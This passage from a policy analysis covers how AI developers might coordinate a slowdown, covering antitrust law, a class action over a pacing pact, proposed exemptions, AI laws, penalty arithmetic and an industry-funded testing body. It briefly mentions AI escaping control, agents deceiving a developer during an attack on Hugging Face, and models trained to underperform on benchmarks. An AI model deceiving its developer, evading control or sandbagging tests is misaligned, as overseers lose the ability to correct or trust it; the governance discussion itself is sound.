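Developers would therefore do better to argue that their cooperation helps competition, an argument the 1978 decision allows. For example, a common test would let buyers compare the safety of products, and companies could then compete on safety.

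### From shared warnings to an agreed pace

The table ranks five forms of cooperation by legal risk. The ranking is an inference from general antitrust principles, and the details of an agreement could change it.

| Form of cooperation | Likely treatment in an American court | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Rule of reason; usually lawful if companies leave out prices and product plans | Low |
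| Common safety tests | Rule of reason; tests help buyers compare products | Low |
| Joint standards that companies may ignore | Rule of reason; unlawful if members use them to shut out a rival | Moderate |
| A shared threshold for release | Uncertain, because it keeps some products off the market | High |
| An agreed pace of development | Probably condemned outright as a limit on output | Very high |

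Even a low legal risk can deter companies from cooperating. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. They had not discussed how to counter it. According to Just Security, companies are cautious because their lawyers cannot tell researchers with confidence what they may say to their counterparts at other companies. It acknowledges that rivalry also keeps the companies apart, and antitrust law is a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not cooperate.

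Standards are riskier because companies can use safety as a pretext. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. They won 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a maker of plastic conduit could sue them.

A shared release threshold could be illegal even if the government would welcome it. The White House has asked developers to voluntarily let it examine new models for 30 days before release. Suppose several companies would prefer to allow 90 days, but each fears losing ground if it alone waits that long. A joint promise to wait would remove that fear, but it would be an agreement among competitors to delay their products.

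An agreement on the pace of research has a discouraging precedent. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing for years to hold back devices that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain one another's work on such devices. The case used antitrust law to protect the public from an alleged agreement not to compete on reducing pollution. An exemption that let AI developers slow one another down might also let them slow down a rival whose safety research made the others look bad.

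Section 1 covers only agreements, so a developer may still lawfully slow down on its own in the hope that its rivals will do the same, and speed up again if they don't. The strategies that sustain cooperation in a repeated game therefore need no exemption. But without talking to one another, developers will struggle to settle what counts as slowing down or to check who has done it.

### The waiver request and *Buist v. Anthropic*

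In his September essay on pacing, Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver is harder to grant than this suggests, because federal agencies can promise not to sue, but only Congress can change what the Sherman Act forbids.

Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The next day, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

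On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal. They say a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption.

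The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on executives' public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in their complaint, which describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They do not accuse the companies of inventing the danger, but the companies' sincerity will make no difference if the court condemns the agreement outright.

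The plaintiffs may find it hardest to show that there was an agreement. "Dario is right" is an opinion, and none of the replies named a date or a speed. Lehane's remark helps them more because it points to private contacts, though companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs must also show harm, and METR's findings give no sign that Anthropic has slowed down. That matters less to their request for an injunction, for which a threat of harm can be enough. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

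Even a weak suit can deter cooperation, because a successful plaintiff collects three times the damage. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the damage would be $240 million and the award $720 million. Any one company in the agreement might have to pay all of it.

This threat works like a fine on cooperation. In the assurance game, A takes care if it thinks the probability *p* that B will do the same is greater than one half. Suppose that keeping a pact costs each company an expected *L* in damages and legal fees. A then takes care only if *p* is greater than 1/(2 − *L*). If *L* is 0.5, A must be more than two-thirds sure that B will take care. If *L* is 1 or more, A will rush however much it trusts B.

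Federal officials have been skeptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later described the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. By then, companies had asked both Congress and regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than a waiver for conversations.

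The administration does favour some coordination. In April, it promised to help companies work together against distillation by Chinese developers. The White House accord also provides for regular meetings on safety standards. But the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' approval does not make an illegal agreement lawful. If companies discussed the timing of releases at those meetings, subscribers could sue over that too.

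### Letters, guidance and exemptions

The companies could get legal protection in several ways, but most of them would not cover an agreed pace.

| Remedy | Would it stop private suits? | Could it cover an agreed pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | No | Only if the Justice Department chose not to object |
| Agency guidance | No | Unlikely |
| Existing law on standards bodies | No, though it can limit damages against the body itself | No |
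| The Banks–Schiff bill | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose | Yes, after notice to the Justice Department |
| A full exemption | Yes | Yes |

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which then says in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, while researchers who find a dangerous flaw may need to call a rival the same day. But the reviews needn't take that long, since early in the Covid pandemic both agencies promised to respond within a week to companies that wanted to cooperate on urgent health needs.

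General guidance would spare companies from asking each time. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and Just Security reports that they have not issued any for AI security. In 2014, the agencies said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained nervous because this statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and in 2015 Congress passed an exemption. That exemption could lapse, because Congress renewed it in February only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

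A 2004 law requires courts to judge the standards work of standards bodies by the rule of reason. A body that has notified the government owes only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit. The law does not extend these protections to the companies that take part.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Defense Production Act, for instance, gives companies a legal defence when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government has sponsored for national defence. But a government that dislikes the idea of a slowdown is unlikely to sponsor an agreement for one.

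### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an antitrust exemption in July, before Amodei asked for one. They also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The version they submitted for the defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 13 July, protected only exchanges of information or assistance, including those meant to coordinate a delay. Ten days later, they introduced a separate bill that also protects the agreement to delay.

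Banks presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and, according to Capitol Releases, called AI a race that "America can't afford to lose". Just Security explains how permitting delays could help America win. Chinese developers can copy an American model's abilities through distillation once they have access to it. If several American companies have comparable models, access to any one of them is enough, so a company that restricts its own model gains little unless the others do the same.

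The U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers much more than China. It lists six kinds of risk, including AI that escapes its operators' control and AI that improves itself dangerously, which were Amodei's two main reasons for pacing. Companies could agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if their sole purpose was to reduce such risks and they first described the plan to the Justice Department in writing. If somebody sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for that purpose.

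Just Security argues that these conditions make abuse highly unlikely, but its writers are not neutral, since they had proposed similar legislation and advised the bill's sponsors. The bill also has gaps. The companies must notify the Justice Department but don't need its approval. The notice is exempt from disclosure under freedom of information law, so customers might never learn of the agreement. The bill sets no time limit on a delay. If a delay meets the conditions, the department can stop it only by showing that it would probably increase the risks overall, however much the delay costs consumers.

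The bill could also fail to protect honest companies. A delay that reduces danger may also save money or give a lagging company time to catch up. The bill allows only an "insubstantial" part of an action to serve other purposes, and a cautious lawyer might advise against relying on that word.

### Experts against an exemption

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of experts whether a joint slowdown should receive special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standards body could handle safety under current law. A third wrote that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and preferred regulation in advance.

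The experts also disagreed about what the present law allows. Several trusted courts to distinguish honest cooperation from a cartel under the rule of reason. One objected that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids judges to weigh safety against competition, and feared that if they did so once, they would end up weighing every other social goal too. This expert wanted agencies to issue guidance, which is easier to withdraw than a law is to repeal. Only one of the quoted experts was open to an exemption, and that expert would have accepted guidance instead.

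Agency guidance would suit the first three forms of cooperation in the table of risks. It would do little to protect an agreement on pace, because agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court or stop subscribers from suing. Experts who want guidance but no exemption therefore in effect oppose letting companies set a common pace by themselves.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They would structure safety talks as a stopgap until Washington provides real leadership. A cartel would ask for the same exemption as a sincere group of companies, but it would have less reason to ask for embedded evaluators and laws as well, as Amodei did, unless it expected to control them. Whatever the motive, an exemption would permit cooperation without requiring it, so Zuckerberg, who opposes a coordinated slowdown, could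 refuse to take part.

### The law in Europe

A pact that Congress had exempted from antitrust law might still be illegal in the European Union, where all the leading American developers have customers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among those it prohibits. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

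But European law also has a written exception, which may cover an agreement that improves products or promotes progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction must be indispensable, and some competition must remain. In 1999, the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling the least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

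American courts would probably refuse to make such a calculation. In Europe, AI developers could at least argue that their customers would be among the victims of a disaster. They would find it harder to show that a private pact was indispensable, because governments could impose the same delay by law.

AI companies may safely lobby together for a law that requires them to slow down. Since 1961, the US Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits, even when competitors seek rules that benefit them. A company that slows down because a statute requires it is not doing so under an agreement with its rivals, so its subscribers would have no grounds for an antitrust suit.

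## What can a state regulator compel, and has it worked?

A law can bind every developer that does business in a country, including those that would never join a pact. The table lists a regulator's main tools from weakest to strongest, along with the number each one changes in the two-company game.

| Tool | What a developer must do | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and report incidents | *p*, the chance a rival gives to its taking care |
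| Risk assessment | Study a model's dangers before using or selling it | What the developer believes it could lose by rushing |
| Audit | Let an outsider check its claims | *q*, the chance of detection, and through it *p* |
| Fine | Pay for breaking a rule | 4 and 1, the payoffs for rushing |
| Liability | Compensate the victims of an accident | The same payoffs, by more when the model is more dangerous |
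| Licence | Wait for approval before release | 4, the advantage of rushing alone |
| Blocking or withdrawal | Stop using or selling a model | The prize for winning |

Liability has an advantage over fines because the regulator doesn't need to know in advance how dangerous a model is. Suppose skipping a month of tests raises the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 to 2 per cent. A developer that would have to pay for all the damage loses $1 billion on average by skipping the tests. One that owns only $20 billion loses at most $200 million on average, so it might skip them. No company could pay for the worst disasters. For liability to work, victims must also be able to trace the harm to the model.

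A licence requires the developer to show that its model is safe before selling it, so the regulator doesn't have to catch unsafe models afterwards. Licences and blocking orders also work on companies too poor to pay a fine.

A regulator's order can also work much faster than a fine. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. The service returned four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million only in December 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026.

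### The laws in force

Most of the laws that now apply to frontier developers rely on disclosure.

| Law | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; a watchdog has accused OpenAI of a breach |
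| New York's RAISE Act | As in California for the main duties | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Begins in January 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures | A public service able to influence opinion | Suspension, plus fines under other laws | Action against thousands of products |

The European Union has the widest powers. Under its AI Act, passed in 2024, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to meet these requirements.

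The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a provider and run its own tests on a model. The Commission can then order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale when the duties took effect into compliance. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, which is too short a time to judge whether they work, since it took two years to fine Elon Musk's social network, X, under its law on online platforms.

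A more serious weakness is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption would probably have covered the prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists the other main duties, which are to publish a safety framework, update it every year, publish a transparency report before releasing a new model, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public.

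According to *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025), the law only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It does not set a level of safety that models must meet. But once a large developer has published a framework, it breaks the law if it fails to follow it, so promises that were previously voluntary become legally binding.

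The first public dispute showed how hard such promises are to enforce. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework did not require the safeguards in that case. A developer can avoid such disputes by promising less, since SB 53 lets it rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

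SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and will create an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The legislature passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. There is no sign yet that these frameworks slow the AI race. METR found that Anthropic's progress was accelerating ten months after California's SB 53 took effect.

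### China's approval system

China's system comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, companies wait for the regulator's clearance before they launch large chatbots. The administration had accepted 346 services by March 2025.

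The first clearances show how a licence can remove the advantage of rushing. Baidu unveiled its chatbot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when several competitors opened theirs too. A company that had prepared early gained little from doing so.

China's rules on generative AI set no fines of their own, so fines come from other statutes. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), and the law on personal data allows up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. The regulator can also suspend a service. In the first months of a campaign that began in April 2025, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products.

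China's enforcement is the most active of any AI law so far, but most of it has little to do with the race among developers. The assessments deal mainly with illegal and politically sensitive content, and the rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. China has shown that a state can make AI developers wait for permission, but not that this makes them more careful about losing control of a model.

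### A fine against a month's head start

To compare these penalties with what a developer could gain by rushing, suppose a company the size of Anthropic could release a model a month early by skipping required tests, and the extra month would bring it $250 million in profit. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, or $2.5 billion a month. The assumed profit is a tenth of a month's revenue. The table gives the average fine the company should expect.

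| Chance of detection | California, one violation | New York, repeat violation | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | $90 million |
| 25% | $0.25 million | $0.75 million | $225 million |
| 50% | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $450 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million | $900 million |

The American fines are too small to deter violations, even if the states catch every offender. A company would have to commit 250 separate violations in California before the maximum fines equalled its gain. The European fine is large enough to deter them if the chance of detection is above 28 per cent.

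Anthropic's revenue has probably grown since April, but the European result holds as long as the profit from rushing stays at a tenth of a month's revenue, because the maximum fine rises with revenue too. That fine is always about eleven days' revenue. If rushing brings in more profit than that, even certain detection will not deter it.

Fast growth can weaken the fine further, because the fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue had grown quickly to an annual rate of about $9 billion by the end of 2025, so its total for that year must have been lower. A fine imposed in 2026 could therefore not have exceeded $270 million. To deter a company from taking the same $250 million gain, the Commission would have had to catch at least 93 per cent of offenders.

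Investors may also value a lead far more than a month's extra sales. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share offering in November valued the company at $1.3 trillion. If an early release raised that value by 0.1%, shareholders would gain $1.3 billion, more than the largest European fine in the table. The fines alone give a company little reason to comply, though it might still do so to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits.

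Suspending the model works better. Suppose the company releases its model 30 days early, and a regulator that catches it immediately suspends the model for 90 days. The model then returns 60 days after it would have been released if the company had finished its tests. If each day on the market is worth the same, the company loses on average by rushing once the chance of detection exceeds one third. This holds whatever a day is worth, so the regulator doesn't need to estimate how much the company gains by rushing.

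### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law, but members of Congress have made three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table shows where the proposals differed in early December 2026.

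| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Stage | Revised in November | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
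| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Limits on pace | None reported | None reported | The regulator may set them |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, under which duties increase with a developer's size. Large developers must publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verifier to assess them continuously. The verifier decides whether a company has reduced the risk of catastrophe enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh what remains. If the verifier finds an imminent danger, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

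The July version also sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation for each day it lasts. A single violation lasting 30 days would cost at most $30 million, far less than the $250 million gain in the example. Its emergency orders are much stronger. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could stop a company from developing, selling or even using it internally. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. These orders could stop an emergency, but the Secretary could not use them to punish a company that had merely skipped its tests.

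Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The Act would make it harder for companies to gain by rushing a release, but licensing releases alone cannot stop them from racing in private.

The SAFE AI Act addresses that problem more directly. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing agency, could require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building a model. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Rep. Sara Jacobs said the proposal would put "real guardrails on frontier models",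 with civil penalties and emergency powers, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act could set the same limit on how fast every American developer advances its AI capabilities. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a common limit reduces danger far more than restraint by one lab does. But a regulator can't easily measure capabilities, and a company that reached its limit on one measure could still advance on others. Limits on inputs, such as the share of computing power that goes to research, are easier to check if inspectors can see the accounts. However, they slow progress less whenever researchers find ways to get more from the same inputs.

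### Amodei's principles

In November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit speed so that AI could not take over all the work of improving itself, and would set a pace for the whole frontier. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a narrower scheme in June, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block models that failed.

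The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three proposals to the November principles, but it may differ from them on liability. The draft would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety regulations should not by itself protect them. Under Amodei's rule, a victim would have to show that the company was careless, which is difficult when only the company fully understands how it built the model. Making the company pay regardless of fault would avoid that problem, but would also penalise careful developers for accidents they could not have foreseen.

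Anthropic's lobbying gives reason to doubt how much regulation it would support. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. A month later, Amodei asked for more in the principles set out in his essay. Whether Anthropic now lobbies for the SAFE AI Act's limits on pace will be better evidence of its intentions than the essay is.

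### Can the law keep up?

Even a good law may take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. A developer that releases a major model every six months would release three in that time. Hashim and colleagues quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if development continues as it is.

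Congress has introduced some AI legislation quickly, but passing it is harder. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte took only seven weeks to turn the core of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, into the first FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Obernolte, the original Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version.

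Hashim and colleagues think a state could act sooner. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor called for powers to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations, starting in January.

Fixed rules can also go out of date. Suppose that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. In just over two years, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took 10²⁶ to train, and so fall outside California's law. Keeping such models covered would require a lower threshold, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act let the regulator only raise its threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it.

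In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of the policy organisation Fathom, argued for letting independent verifiers compete instead of trying to write perfect rules. Verifiers can update a test faster than a legislature can amend a law. But a government still has to decide what the tests must show, or developers will choose the least demanding verifier.

### Who would do the testing?

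A legal duty to test models is only as effective as the agency that enforces it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposal for testing before release would bind companies only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If CAISI can test 20 models a year and companies submit 30, lawmakers must decide what happens to the other ten. Making them wait would delay even careful developers, but letting them go ahead after a deadline would allow companies to overwhelm the testers by submitting more models.

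The small number of frontier developers makes the problem more manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five and suggests that the government could test their models faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could. Judging by the staff METR needed for its study of Anthropic, a dozen or so people could do similar work at five companies at once. A regulator would need many more to test every dangerous capability, and it would have to compete for them with companies that pay far better. Even so, the cost would be tiny compared with what the developers spend.

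Regulators may also lack the knowledge to write sensible rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have burdened companies and still missed the real risks. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. The attack on Hugging Face supports this view, though it also suggests that companies can misunderstand their own accidents at first. A good law would therefore let regulators change the tests as they learn.

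### What caution costs

Industry groups object that audits expose trade secrets and slow innovation. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, raised the trade-secret objection to the Great American AI Act in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Confidential audits and penalties for leaks would reduce the risk of exposure but not remove it. Exempting smaller developers would limit the burden, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers do, but a small company with a dangerous model may then face only light checks.

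Delaying a new model deprives the public of its benefits. Suppose the model would benefit its users by $1 billion a month more than the one it replaces. A month of testing is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than one percentage point. Officials will tend to be too cautious, because voters blame them for a disaster but seldom notice a cure that arrives a month late. Developers tend not to be cautious enough, because they collect much of the benefit and bear only part of the harm. A duty to weigh benefits against risks, as in the July FRONTIER Act, makes sense only if someone independent does the weighing.

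A government could also abuse the power to block models. Amodei wants that power limited to specific dangers, with protection against political favouritism. The July FRONTIER Act would require a written finding, let a company challenge an order in court, and forbid federal officials from restricting a model for catastrophic risk in any other way. That would stop a president from inventing a threat in order to punish a company, but it could also stop officials from acting on a real but unforeseen danger.

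### Washington and the states

For much of 2026, the main fight in Congress was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Developers dislike having to satisfy several sets of rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override several states' frontier AI laws.

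In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The first FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption clause but still targeted the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups sent senators a letter, published by ARI (2026), urging Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

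The three proposals now before Congress would all let states set stricter rules. Amodei also wants a federal law that mainly sets minimum standards and leaves states free to exceed them in most areas. Letting states go further is probably better for safety, because a weak federal law that blocked them could leave developers less constrained than they are now. It also lets one state test a regulatory tool before others adopt it.

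Developers' compliance costs are lower than one might expect from the number of states, because a company that sells one model across the country can usually satisfy every state by following the strictest rule. It has a serious problem only if two states' requirements conflict, or if several agencies require the same information in different forms. Congress could solve the second problem by having all the agencies accept one report. Stricter state rules would still give California, where most of the leading developers are based, a large say in how the whole country regulates AI.

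## Could an industry-funded body do the regulator's work?

Governments find it hard to hire people who can test frontier models, because the companies that build the models pay far more. An industry could instead pay for its own inspectors under government supervision. American stockbrokers have done so since the 1930s, and in July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar arrangement for AI.

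### Why brokers obey

The brokers' self-regulatory organisation is now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses people who work in the trade and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

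| Feature | How it works | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong | A firm can't escape a rule by resigning |
| Fees | Firms pay according to their income, staff and trading | FINRA can spend more than $1 billion a year without asking Congress |
| Examinations | FINRA examines each firm at least every four years, and riskier ones more often | Offenders are likelier to get caught |
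| Demands for information | Members must hand over records and answer questions | Anyone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry |
| Fines | The largest, $57 million, fell on the trading app Robinhood in 2021 | Breaking a rule pays less |
| Expulsion | An expelled firm has to stop trading for the public | It deters firms too poor to pay a fine |
| SEC oversight | The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals and can change the rules itself | Members can't simply vote for lax rules |

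Compulsory membership matters most, because the other powers depend on it. If belonging to a voluntary body is worth *M* to company A, perhaps because some customers insist on it, A will resign rather than pay a fine larger than *M*. In the two-company game, a body that catches a share *q* of offenders can therefore deter A only if *qM* is greater than 1. A broker, for which membership is compulsory, would lose its whole business by resigning.

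This lets FINRA impose large penalties. Robinhood's fine was about 6 per cent of its revenue in the previous year, twice the maximum fine, as a share of turnover, that a developer faces under the European Union's AI Act.

A private body can't have final authority, however. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private organisation can exercise. For the same reason, an AI body that could keep models off the American market would probably need a public agency to oversee it.

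FINRA's record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Bernard Madoff, who had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor, ran an enormous fraud for many years while the self-regulator and the SEC examined his firm.

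### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that the United States create a standards body under federal oversight. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. The industry would provide most of the money, enough to attract first-rate staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests need. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

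The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. Any model that scored above the threshold would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer published the weights. Models below it would be exempt. Developers would share their frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

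Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers. Hassabis does not explain how the body would decide on a slowdown or what would happen to a company that refused.

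A threshold based on test scores has one advantage over the computing thresholds in current laws, since a developer can't avoid it by training an equally capable model with less computing power. But a developer could avoid it by training its model to do badly on the benchmarks. The compulsory test would also apply only to releases, so it would miss prototypes like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face.

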